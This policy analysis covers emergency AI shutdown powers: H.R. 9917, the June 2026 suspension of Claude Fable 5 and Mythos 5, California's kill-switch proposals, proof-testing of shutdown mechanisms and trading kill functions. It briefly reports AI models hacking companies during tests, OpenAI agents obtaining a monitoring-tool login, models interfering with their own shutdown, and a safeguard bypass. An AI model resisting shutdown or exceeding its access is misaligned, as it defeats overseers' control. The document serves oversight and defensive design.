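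By early August, models from Anthropic and Meta, as well as OpenAI, had hacked other companies during cybersecurity tests, according to a CNBC report that Rep. Ted Lieu's office reposted. Lieu cited such hacks as a reason to pass the bill quickly, but the bill's exclusion for tests might exempt them. Congress could resolve this by excluding only tests whose effects stay inside the test environment.

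### The export controls of June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive required it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees.

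The directive did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. By midnight they were offline worldwide, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Anthropic's other models remained available. A restriction on some users can therefore become a shutdown for all if a company cannot tell its users apart. H.R. 9917 would require companies to be able to suspend particular users, but not to verify anyone's nationality.

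The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards by prompting it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, which makes the finding easier to check.

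Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. On 26 June the government approved renewed access to Mythos for some American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models after 18 days. Fable became publicly available again the next day. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it no longer needed a licence to export the models. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, a much broader aim than fixing one gap in the safeguards.

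### The legal basis for the June order

Just Security, an online law journal, thought the order most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Here it applied the method to an online service, and counted a foreign employee in the United States as an export destination.

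The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible but the facts "murky". An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog was more doubtful that the rules fit the order. One rule Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence uses by users from specific countries, including Russia and China, but the order applied to all foreigners. The letter also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The government withdrew the order after 18 days, so courts had little time to examine these questions.

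There was no interagency review either. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). H.R. 9917 would improve on this by requiring consultation, a report to Congress and a route to a specific court. But it would not repeal or limit the export-control power, so a government that found the new procedure inconvenient could still use the old one.

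The bill might not have applied in June, because nobody reported that Fable had pursued a goal of its own, and Amazon's researchers found the bypass through what appears to have been structured testing. Lieu uses the episode to argue for milder options than a worldwide shutdown. His bill would provide them for covered incidents, but it probably would not have given the government any in this case.

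### California's proposed power

California could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency under recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom released on 18 November. Companies would have to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The recommendations, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came from the state's Government Operations Agency, which worked with the state's emergency services office and four outside advisers.

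The state would step in when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong, according to *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters article published in Lost Coast Outpost. This trigger would be narrower than the federal one in that the company would have the first chance to act. H.R. 9917 has no such condition, so the Secretary could issue an order to a company that was already dealing with the problem.

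California would also require companies to report a critical safety incident within 48 hours, rather than the present 15 days. The shorter deadline matters for an emergency power because officials cannot respond to an incident that only the company knows about. H.R. 9917 would allow 15 days, by which time a shutdown order might be too late to prevent most of the harm. Independent verification organizations, the private assessors that California plans to certify, would check the companies' safety arrangements. The agency recommends that the state be able to revoke the licences of assessors that lack independence or expertise.

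A separate recommendation would let the state cap companies' use of AI to develop more powerful AI. The state could impose this cap before an emergency, and the cap would not necessarily require a company to shut its model down.

None of this has legal force. Legislators could not introduce bills until they returned to Sacramento on 7 December, and Newsom is about to leave office. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with legislators to put "real shutdown authority into law". They will have to settle what counts as an emergency, which official decides, and how a company can appeal. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) described Newsom's September order as a revival of parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024. The November proposal goes further than that bill, which would have required the state to ask a court for a shutdown order.

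The state can already go to court after an attack. In the week of the announcement, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI to hold it liable for cyberattacks by its agents. A lawsuit gives the company a full chance to defend itself, but it is a slow way to stop an attack that may be over in days.

### The debate over government power

The lawyers Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that proposals for kill switches leave it "dangerously unclear" who would use them, on what, and when. H.R. 9917 is clear about who decides, so their criticism applies better to the bill's definition of loss of control. It also applies to California's idea of an emergency, which no bill yet defines.

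Some conservatives fear political misuse. *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026), on the website Townhall, mocked the bill as a response to science fiction, under a headline warning that government could shut down AI "on a whim". The headline overstates the power, since the Secretary would need a covered incident and would have to defend the order in court if the company challenged it. But the worry is reasonable, because a company could lose many customers in a week offline even if it eventually won, so the threat of an order might be enough to make it accept unrelated demands. The bill also exempts companies' nonpublic submissions from public-records laws, which protects trade secrets but would make it harder for outsiders to spot an order issued on a pretext.

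Supporters can reply that the government already has a cruder power, which it used in June. Lieu says his bill would give the government "clear authority and process". This is a good argument for a statute, but it would be stronger if the statute replaced the export-control route. Anthropic's position is close to Lieu's in principle. The company objected to the directive but said that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

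Much of the support for H.R. 9917 concerns the shutdown mechanism more than the power to order its use. In Roll Call, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI points out that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems, and Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation calls the bill a "commonsense safeguard". A legislator could agree with both and still want an independent body to issue the orders. Lieu also argues that the bill would not hold back innovation, because it does not slow down how companies build their models. That is true of the general duty, but an indefinite order against a company's best model would surely slow that company down.

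How much a shutdown harms users depends on what other models they can use. Anthropic described Fable as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and its customers in June could switch to an older Claude model. An order that covered a whole family of models would leave users fewer choices. The Secretary could reduce the harm by restricting one capability or letting essential users continue, but the bill does not require the Secretary to try either before ordering a shutdown. It also doesn't require the government to warn users before an order takes effect.

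Officials might also misjudge an incident. CISA's expertise is mainly in network security, and it lost about a third of its staff in 2025. The government's specialists in testing AI models work at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), so the duty to consult the Commerce Secretary could bring them in. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both its old and new safeguards and considered them extremely strong. If that is right, consulting those researchers before sending the June letter might have avoided an 18-day interruption.

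More staff would not solve the whole problem. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on another federal framework, warned that there is no agreed way to evaluate "loss of control". Under that framework, CAISI would develop methods later, together with the companies it would measure. Until such methods exist, the Secretary and the company could look at the same logs and disagree about whether an incident had occurred.

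### Conflicting state and federal orders

If California and the federal government both had emergency powers, a company could usually obey both by following the stricter order, because H.R. 9917 would let the Secretary restrict a model but not force a company to keep one running. The conflict would be harder to resolve if California ordered a full shutdown after the Secretary had decided that suspending a few accounts was enough. The company might argue that the state was interfering with a federal decision about what was proportionate. The bill has no clause on whether it preempts, or overrides, state law, so a court would have to decide. Meanwhile, customers in the other 49 states would lose access because of officials they did not elect.

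The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bipartisan House bill, could change who may order a shutdown. Broadband Breakfast reports that the introduced version would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. This might leave California free to order shutdowns but unable to require the 48-hour reports that would show when one was needed. Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, issued a summary on 19 November under which the bill would instead keep state laws that protect the public more than the federal law does. By late November, the bill's text had not been changed to match the summary.

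Lieu accepts that federal rules may displace state ones, but he would reject a bill that stopped states from going further. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that if Congress cancels state laws at once and the federal system takes years to build, there may be a period when neither the states nor the federal government can act.

### Emergency orders in aviation and nuclear power

American aviation law contains time limits much like those in H.R. 9917. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) suspends or revokes a certificate with immediate effect, the pilot or airline has 48 hours to ask a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, to review whether there is really an emergency. The Board must decide within five days, and if it finds no emergency, the order does not apply while the appeal continues. H.R. 9917 does not provide for an independent reviewer.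 Its drafters may have borrowed the time limits from aviation law, though the bill cites no source.

The FAA can also ground a whole type of aircraft. It grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people, and kept it on the ground for 20 months. Many other countries had already done so. The FAA had far more technical staff than CISA has for AI, but it had relied heavily on Boeing's own assessments. An AI regulator that depended on developers for evidence could be slow for the same reason.

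The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a reactor to shut down immediately if public health or safety requires it. The operator can argue to a hearing officer or board that the order should not take effect immediately because it rests on "mere suspicion" rather than adequate evidence. H.R. 9917 sets no standard of evidence for the Secretary's finding, so a court would probably apply the general rule that an agency must not act arbitrarily.

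In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty, although no accident had happened. H.R. 9917 would allow a similar order to an AI company only after a covered incident, even if nobody was watching the company's monitoring alerts at night. The commission also licenses every reactor and stations its own inspectors at the plants, so it can see problems without waiting for the operator to report them. The Secretary of Homeland Security could subpoena documents and open an investigation, but would have no permanent inspectors at AI companies.

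## How a shutdown mechanism is tested

An emergency shutdown order won't work if the company's shutdown switch is broken, and a switch that nobody uses can stay broken for years without anyone knowing. Similarly, a dead smoke alarm can go unnoticed until someone tests it or a fire starts. Engineers look for hidden faults like these with proof tests, in which they operate a normally idle safety device to see whether it still works.

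Neither California nor Montana requires AI companies to proof-test a shutdown mechanism, but operators of reactors, chemical plants and drilling rigs have run such tests for decades. Their experience supports testing, although at least one device failed when its crew needed it, even though they had tested it regularly.

### The arithmetic of hidden faults

Engineers usually rate an idle device by its average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it doesn't work when somebody needs it. Suppose hidden dangerous faults occur at a rate of λ per hour and engineers test the device every T hours. After t hours without a test, the chance that a fault has appeared is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt as long as λt is small. The chance therefore climbs in a nearly straight line from zero just after one test to λT just before the next. Its average is half the peak:

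*average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT / 2*

An emergency valve might develop 0.000002 hidden dangerous faults per hour, or about one every 57 years. If it is tested yearly (every 8,760 hours), the average chance that it will fail when needed is 0.000002 × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.9 percent. Monthly testing (every 730 hours) lowers this to about 0.07 percent. IEC 61508, the general international standard for automatic safety systems, has four levels of reliability. On this measure alone, monthly testing would move the valve from level 2 to the stricter level 3.

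These figures assume that the test finds every fault. In practice, a technician may confirm that the valve moves but not that it seals. Suppose the yearly test finds only 60 percent of faults, and the rest stay hidden until a complete overhaul after ten years, or 87,600 hours. The average is then the sum of two parts:

*(0.6 × λ × 8,760 / 2) + (0.4 × λ × 87,600 / 2) ≈ 0.5% + 3.5% = 4.0%*

The valve is more than four times as likely to fail as the simple formula suggests. Testing it every month would reduce its total chance of failure only to 3.5 percent. A law that specifies how often a company must test, but not what the test must cover, therefore omits the factor that matters more in this example.

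The approximation also assumes that faults appear at random and at a constant rate, that engineers repair them immediately and completely, and that the test does not damage the device. Finally, it assumes that emergencies are no more likely when the device is broken, which is doubtful if the same event can both break the device and cause an emergency.

### Why software needs a different schedule

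Software usually breaks when somebody changes it, not through wear, so a constant hourly fault rate describes it badly. Suppose a developer updates its AI service every week, and one update in 500 disables the shutdown command. If the developer tests the command once a year, the chance that it is broken averages about 5 percent and reaches about 10 percent just before the next test. Testing the command on every update before installing it would keep most of these faults out of the live service.

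A developer should test its shutdown mechanism after each change that could affect it. Some of these changes don't involve the model or its code. The company may start using another cloud provider, or the only engineer with the right password may leave. A yearly test is still worthwhile because it can catch changes that nobody recognised as relevant.

IEC 61508 requires engineers to estimate failure rates for hardware, but its requirements for software mainly cover how they write, check and modify the code.

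A run of successful drills is also limited evidence that a shutdown mechanism is reliable. If a developer stops its service in all twelve monthly drills, the true failure probability could still be as high as 22 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. The developer would need about 300 successes in a row to bring that limit down to 1 percent, and the system would have to stay the same throughout. A developer that claims high reliability therefore needs other evidence too, such as an analysis of all the ways the mechanism could fail.

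### The Salem reactor in 1983

On 25 February 1983, a safety device and its backup failed together at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. Either of two circuit breakers can stop the reactor by cutting power to the machinery that holds up the control rods, which then fall into the core under their own weight. Unit 1 was running at about 12 percent power when the water level in a steam generator fell too low. The protection system signalled both breakers to open, but neither did. The operators noticed and shut the reactor down by hand about 30 seconds later.

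Investigators then discovered that the automatic shutdown had also failed three days earlier. The operators had used the manual control at almost the same moment as the automatic signal, so the reactor stopped and nobody realised that the automatic shutdown was broken.

The breakers had the same design and the same poor maintenance. The automatic signal relied on a device that had become worn, dirty and short of lubricant. The manual control also operated a separate electromagnetic device on each breaker, and that device worked.

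A second identical device adds less protection if some faults affect both. If each device had the fault rate of the valve above and a complete yearly test, and their faults were independent, both would be broken at once about 0.01 percent of the time. If one fault in ten affected both, the figure would be about 0.1 percent. An AI company that installed the same shutdown program on two servers would have this problem, because both copies would contain the same bugs.

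After Salem, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told operators of similar plants to connect the automatic signal to the electromagnetic device as well, and to test the two devices separately, because a combined test could pass with only one working. In 1984, after considering it for more than a decade, the commission adopted a rule requiring a second, different means of protection in case the normal shutdown system failed. At plants built by Westinghouse, such as Salem, this equipment starts a backup water supply and stops the turbine. Pressurised-water reactors from two other manufacturers also needed a separate system for dropping the rods.

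### The Deepwater Horizon in 2010

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico had a blowout preventer, a stack of large valves on the seabed meant to close the well in an emergency. Its last resort was a pair of blades designed to cut the drill pipe and seal the well. When the well blew out on 20 April 2010, the preventer did not seal it. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days.

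The crew had tested the preventer regularly, including in the two weeks before the blowout. But a routine test closes the blades with no pipe between them, because a realistic test would destroy the pipe. During the accident the pipe buckled and moved off-centre, and the blades cut it only partly. Det Norske Veritas, which examined the preventer for the US government, disagreed with the US Chemical Safety Board about when the blades closed, but both found that the pipe had buckled.

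In its 2014 report, the Chemical Safety Board also described wiring faults in both of the preventer's control units. One fault had drained a battery that its unit needed. The other unit probably worked only because another flat battery happened to cancel out its wiring fault. The routine tests had revealed neither problem.

The test interval, T, was already short, but the tests did not cover a buckled pipe. More frequent tests of the same kind would not have shown whether the blades could cut one. Federal regulators later required blowout preventers that can centre the pipe while they cut it.

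### A test plan for an AI service

The table below shows a possible plan for a developer that runs a frontier model. The intervals are illustrative, because none of the AI laws and bills discussed so far sets any.

| What to switch off | Where | What to measure | Who watches | When to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A test account and the agents it runs | Live service | Time to the last accepted request; tasks still running elsewhere | Automatic monitor that alerts staff on call | Daily, and after every update |
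| A twentieth of the servers that run the model | Live service | Time to the last output; servers that restart by themselves | Operations staff and an internal auditor | Monthly, and after changes to the serving software |
| Every copy of the model, including those at cloud partners | Rehearsal before release; live service at a quiet hour | Copies missed; time from order to last output; customers who reach a fallback | Outside verifier | Yearly, and before each new model |
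| A training run | The real run, just after it saves the weights | Machines still computing; whether anyone can restart the run without permission | Internal auditor | Once in each long run |
| An AI system's control of a power plant or hospital system | Simulator, then the real operation at a quiet hour | Time until people run the operation safely | Deployer's safety engineer | Every few months for each shift |

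Switching off a twentieth of the servers is similar to how chemical plants test emergency valves. Engineers move a valve part of the way to check that it isn't stuck, which lets the plant keep running but doesn't show whether the valve closes fully. Likewise, a partial shutdown can show that the command works, but not whether the developer knows where every copy runs. OpenAI needed several days to find one version of the model family involved in the Hugging Face breach, and only a test that covers all copies would reveal that kind of gap.

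Large internet services are designed to resist being switched off. They use software that keeps a set number of copies running by starting a new one whenever a copy stops. An operator who ends the copies without changing that number may see them return within seconds. The tester should therefore check again for running copies after a minute, an hour and a day.

A test also needs to measure the result directly. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a control-room light showed that the system had signalled a relief valve to close, but the valve was stuck open. The operators took the light to mean that the valve was closed, and it was more than two hours before anyone stopped the leak. A "shutdown complete" message on a dashboard may likewise mean only that the system sent a command. An independent tester can send requests to the model from outside and check whether the servers are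 still producing outputs or drawing as much power as before.

After Deepwater Horizon, it would be unwise to test a shutdown mechanism only on a quiet weekday with every engineer present. Some drills should be unannounced and take place at a weekend, under heavy load, or without the company's usual login system. When a faulty command disconnected Facebook's data centres from the internet in October 2021, its engineers also lost many of the internal tools they would have used to fix it. A shutdown team could have the same problem if its controls depended on the network it was trying to disconnect.

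The plan should test automatic and manual shutdown separately, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required after the incidents at the Salem nuclear plant. If an automatic limit stops the model just as an engineer presses the button, the test shows only that at least one of the two mechanisms works.

The company should decide in advance what counts as failure. If it allows ten minutes to stop every copy and one copy is still running after eleven, the drill has failed, even if everyone found it useful. The company should then repair the mechanism and repeat the test before it releases another model.

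### The cost of testing a live service

A full shutdown disrupts a live service, but a short one need not disrupt it much. If a developer promises customers that its service will work 99.9 percent of the time, a 20-minute drill would use about 4 percent of the almost nine hours of interruptions allowed each year. If an earlier model handled requests during the drill, many customers would not lose service, and the developer would also test its fallback.

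Netflix has shown that companies can routinely switch off parts of a live service. Its Chaos Monkey program shuts down servers at random during working hours, when engineers are available to deal with the effects. Netflix wants its service to survive the loss of a server, whereas a shutdown drill checks that a system stops. But both tests reveal dependencies that a diagram of the system may leave out.

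Tests can cause accidents. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a test of whether a slowing turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps. An AI developer should begin with a rehearsal system, then switch off a small part of the live service, and attempt a full shutdown only after critical customers have confirmed their fallbacks. A hospital that can't tolerate a planned 20-minute interruption is not ready for an emergency shutdown order that comes without notice.

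### What developers have published

No frontier developer appears to have published the results of a planned shutdown drill, so the nearest public evidence comes from real events. After the Commerce Department's directive in June 2026, Anthropic took two models offline worldwide in under seven hours, including the time its managers spent reading the letter and deciding what to do, but OpenAI's shutdown in July went on for days. These events show that companies can withdraw models from service, but not how long the switch itself takes or how well customers' fallbacks work.

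Some companies may not have settled who can order a shutdown. In the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared companies' safety practices. The reviewers noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller safety frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked "genuinely independent audits" and "clear decision authority". A drill would quickly expose the missing authority, because someone would have to give the order.

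Companies have reasons to keep the details of their shutdown controls private, since a description could help someone disable them. They could still publish the date of a drill, the share of copies it covered, the time to the last output and whether an outsider watched. According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), California's SB 53, which is in force, relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose evidence, while enabling government bodies to check their claims. Drill results would give officials specific claims to check.

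### California's plan for outside verification

In California's Executive Order N-9-26, Governor Newsom asked about the "technical feasibility and potential efficacy" of having an independent verification organization check a kill switch "on an ongoing basis". He also asked about placing these organizations in large developers' offices for periodic audits and having them check the companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments. In a statement in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), Jason Goldman, an adviser on the project, counted "whether a model can be reliably shut down" among the hardest questions in AI safety governance.

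Nobody can test a full shutdown continuously, because the service would never run. An organization could continuously check parts of the mechanism, for instance by blocking a test account every hour and confirming that the shutdown team's logins still worked, but it would still need occasional full drills. In the valve example, a test that found 60 percent of faults would leave the average failure probability at about 3.5 percent even if engineers ran it every hour, because the other 40 percent would stay hidden until the overhaul. Verifiers who worked at the company could watch unannounced drills and read the original logs, whereas an annual visitor would see mostly what the company had prepared.

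Two new California laws could supply the verifiers. Newsom signed both on 9 September 2026, and his order then moved up the Government Operations Agency's deadlines.

| Law | What the agency must do | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Set criteria and procedures for designating independent verification organizations | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| AB 1405 | Open a public registry of AI auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |

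Newsom's successor could withdraw the order, in which case the later deadlines in the laws would apply.

SB 813 requires the agency to consider whether an organization has enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. The organization may accept payment from those companies at market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing organizations for failings such as false statements and cybersecurity lapses. Cybersecurity is particularly relevant to shutdown because a verifier's notes on how to disable a frontier model would be valuable to an attacker.

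The main limitation is that developers and deployers don't have to hire one of these organizations. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), says so expressly, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. A developer may still have a reason to hire one, because a court can consider an audit that followed a recognised standard as evidence in a lawsuit over harm, though the audit would not settle the case. The law also doesn't mention shutdown, so the agency would have to decide whether its criteria should include expertise in shutdown testing.

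AB 1405 regulates auditors more broadly. From January 2029, only registered auditors may conduct a "covered AI audit", which assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Newsom's order would open the registry more than a year earlier but does not change when the ban on unregistered auditors begins. Since state law does not require a kill switch, a shutdown test might not count as a covered audit. It might count if the developer had promised a switch in its SB 53 safety framework, because developers must comply with their own frameworks.

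Where AB 1405 applies, its rules would suit a shutdown test well. Auditors may not evaluate their own work, so a consultant who designed the switch could not certify it. The audit report must describe what the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in evidence or access. If an auditor tested the command on one group of servers but never saw the cloud partners' copies, the report would have to say so. But according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor does not have to give the report to anyone except the company, so customers and the public might never see it.

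The agency's November recommendations go further and would require companies to undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California. A shutdown switch could therefore be tested before any customer used the model. Developers of large systems would also have to "demonstrate the ability to shut down models in emergencies", as Lost Coast Outpost reported. A demonstration requires a test, whereas a verifier can approve a written shutdown protocol without anyone trying it.

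The agency also suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to evaluations, so that companies no longer choose their own auditors. None of this is law yet. Legislators who draft a bill will have to decide what a demonstration must include, since a company could meet a loosely worded requirement by stopping one server when demand is low.

### A switch outside the model

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines whether an AI system could have its own reasons to accept being switched off. It analyses a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. Suppose the robot believes that an action has an 80 percent chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 20 percent chance of being worth −20. If the robot acts immediately, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or 4. If it waits for a person who knows which case is true and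 stops only the harmful action, the expected value is 0.8 × 10, or 8, so the robot does better by letting the person decide. But this advantage disappears if the robot is certain about what the person wants, and it can disappear if the robot expects the person to make mistakes. The result applies to an idealised robot that is trying to serve the person, and today's models may not behave that way. In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research reported that some models had interfered with their own shutdown in tests.

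A developer should not count a model's cooperation as part of its ability to shut the model down. A model that cooperated in a thousand tests might behave differently in a new situation or after further training, so the developer would have to repeat the tests for each new version. Training a model to accept shutdown is still useful, because it may prevent an emergency or make one easier to handle.

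A switch in the servers, network or power supply can work the same way whatever the model does. The developer can rehearse a shutdown with a harmless model, and the results remain relevant after the model's weights change, as long as the equipment and software around the model stay the same. An outside verifier can also check such a switch more easily, without having to understand why the model behaves as it does.

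The model's agents must also be unable to reach the switch. An agent that obtained the login for a shutdown system, as OpenAI's agents did for a monitoring tool in July 2026, might be able to disable the system even if it ran on a separate computer. The developer should keep the login on equipment the agents cannot reach and have a second, different way to shut the model down, such as staff who can disconnect the servers by hand. In some drills, a team of testers with the same access as the agents should try to stop the shutdown from working.

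## Trading algorithms: a field with both requirements

The European Union has required investment firms to have an off-switch for their automated trading and to review that trading every year since January 2018. Trading programs send orders faster than anyone can read them, and a faulty program can lose hundreds of millions of dollars within an hour. American brokers must also review their trading controls every year, but the US rule mainly covers blocking bad orders and does not expressly require an off-switch. The EU and US rules are both in force and are the closest precedent for the two duties that Montana dropped from its AI bill.

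### The European kill function

The EU rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually known as RTS 6. The United Kingdom kept a version in its own law when it left the EU. The regulation covers firms whose programs decide details of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with little or no human involvement.

A firm must be able to "cancel immediately" any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the exchanges and other trading venues it uses. The regulation calls this ability "kill functionality". An unexecuted order is an offer to buy or sell that nobody has accepted yet. The firm must know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order so that it can cancel selectively.

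Cancelling orders does not undo completed trades or stop the program from sending new orders. RTS 6 covers the program in its business continuity rules, which require the firm to have a policy on when to use the kill function, arrangements for shutting down an algorithm, and another way to manage the remaining orders and positions. The firm must be able to shut the algorithm down without causing disorderly trading, which is the equivalent of a safe state. It must review and test all these arrangements every year.

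The regulation does not reserve the kill function for a particular job, but compliance staff, who check that the firm obeys the rules, must have direct access to it or be able "at all times" to contact someone who does. The trader in charge of an algorithm and a risk-control team that does not report to that trader must both monitor the algorithm in real time. Their systems must produce alerts within five seconds of the triggering event. The firm must also test whether people with enough authority can reach one another outside trading hours. These duties cover the detection and decision steps of the time budget, which the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, leaves to the company.

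The trading system must automatically disable itself after a preset number of repeated executions of a strategy and stay off until a designated employee turns it back on.

### The yearly self-assessment

Article 9 of RTS 6 requires each firm to assess itself once a year and write a validation report. The firm must examine its trading systems, algorithms and strategies, its arrangements for approving them and assigning responsibility, its business continuity plans, and its overall compliance with EU law on algorithmic trading. The risk-management staff write the report with help from people with technical knowledge. Internal auditors check it if the firm has any, and senior management must approve it. The firm must then fix any deficiencies it finds, but the article does not set a deadline or require an outside auditor or publication of the report.

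The assessment includes a stress test. The firm must check that its systems and controls, including the kill function, can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. The test must not affect live trading, so it may miss faults that exist only in the live system.

RTS 6 also requires controls on material changes, which suits software better than a yearly check alone. Someone chosen by senior management must review any material change to the live trading environment before the firm makes it, and the firm must record who made and approved each material software change.

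Article 9 appears to have been stable. Better Regulation's *Article 9 Annual self-assessment and validation* (2018), an entry in a legal database, lists the version of 3 January 2018 as applicable, with no known changes. Article 9 was still the basis for supervision in February 2026, when ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, issued its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). According to a law firm's summary, Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*, national regulators should check how firms consider their use of AI in the Article 9 assessment, and firms should be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions.

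### The American market access rule

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010. It applies to brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or a similar system, or that let customers do so through them. The rule (Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires controls that reject an order before it reaches the market if it would take the firm or a customer over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders that have an implausible price or size or appear to be duplicates.

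The broker must review the effectiveness of these controls at least once a year, follow written procedures and document the result. The chief executive must also certify every year that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place, as the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains. Signing the certification makes it harder for a chief executive to blame junior staff for a neglected review. In its *Market Access Rule* guidance, FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, describes periodic tests as the basis for that certification.

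| Subject | EU, RTS 6 | US, Rule 15c3-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Off-switch | Cancel all unexecuted orders immediately; shut down algorithms in an orderly way | No express duty |
| Automatic blocks | Limits on price, size, volume and repeated executions | Limits on credit, capital, price and size; duplicate orders |
| Yearly review | Self-assessment, validation report and stress test | Documented review of the controls' effectiveness |
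| Who signs | Senior management approves the report | Chief executive certifies compliance |
| Faults found | Firm must remedy them | Firm must address them promptly |

The yearly work is fairly cheap. PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely* reports the SEC's estimate that 500 firms each spend about 160 hours a year at $448 an hour, plus $20,500 on outside hardware and software. That comes to about $92,000 per firm, or $46 million in total. The estimate comes from a review of paperwork burdens and probably leaves out much of the cost of building good controls.

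### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital lost about ten times that $46 million in a single morning. It handled roughly a tenth of all trading in American listed shares and had been subject to the market access rule for a year.

The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the accident to a feature called Power Peg in the program that routed Knight's orders to exchanges. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 the firm moved the function Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, without retesting the old code. In late July 2012 a technician missed one of the router's eight servers when installing new software. The new software reused the signal that had once activated Power Peg. No second technician checked the installation, because Knight had no written procedure requiring it.

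| Time on 1 August | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:01 a.m. | Knight's system starts sending staff e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled" |
| By 9:30 | Staff have received 97 of these e-mails, and nobody has acted on them |
| 9:30 | The market opens; the eighth server begins sending endless orders; senior staff see large positions building up |
| Next 45 minutes | Technicians look for the fault while the router keeps trading; they remove the new software from the seven good servers, which then start to run Power Peg too |
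| About 10:15 | Knight stops the orders |

Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in response to 212 customer orders. It accidentally bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of others. Getting out of these positions cost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the router ran.

Senior staff noticed the positions at once but did not know where they came from, because the account holding them collected trades from several sources. The monitoring screen did not display the firm's limits or raise automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. The firm also had no procedure for halting the router and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians tried to repair the router while it was still trading.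 Knight's delay came after staff had seen the trouble and before they cut the connection, whereas most of OpenAI's delay in July 2026 came before anyone understood the danger.

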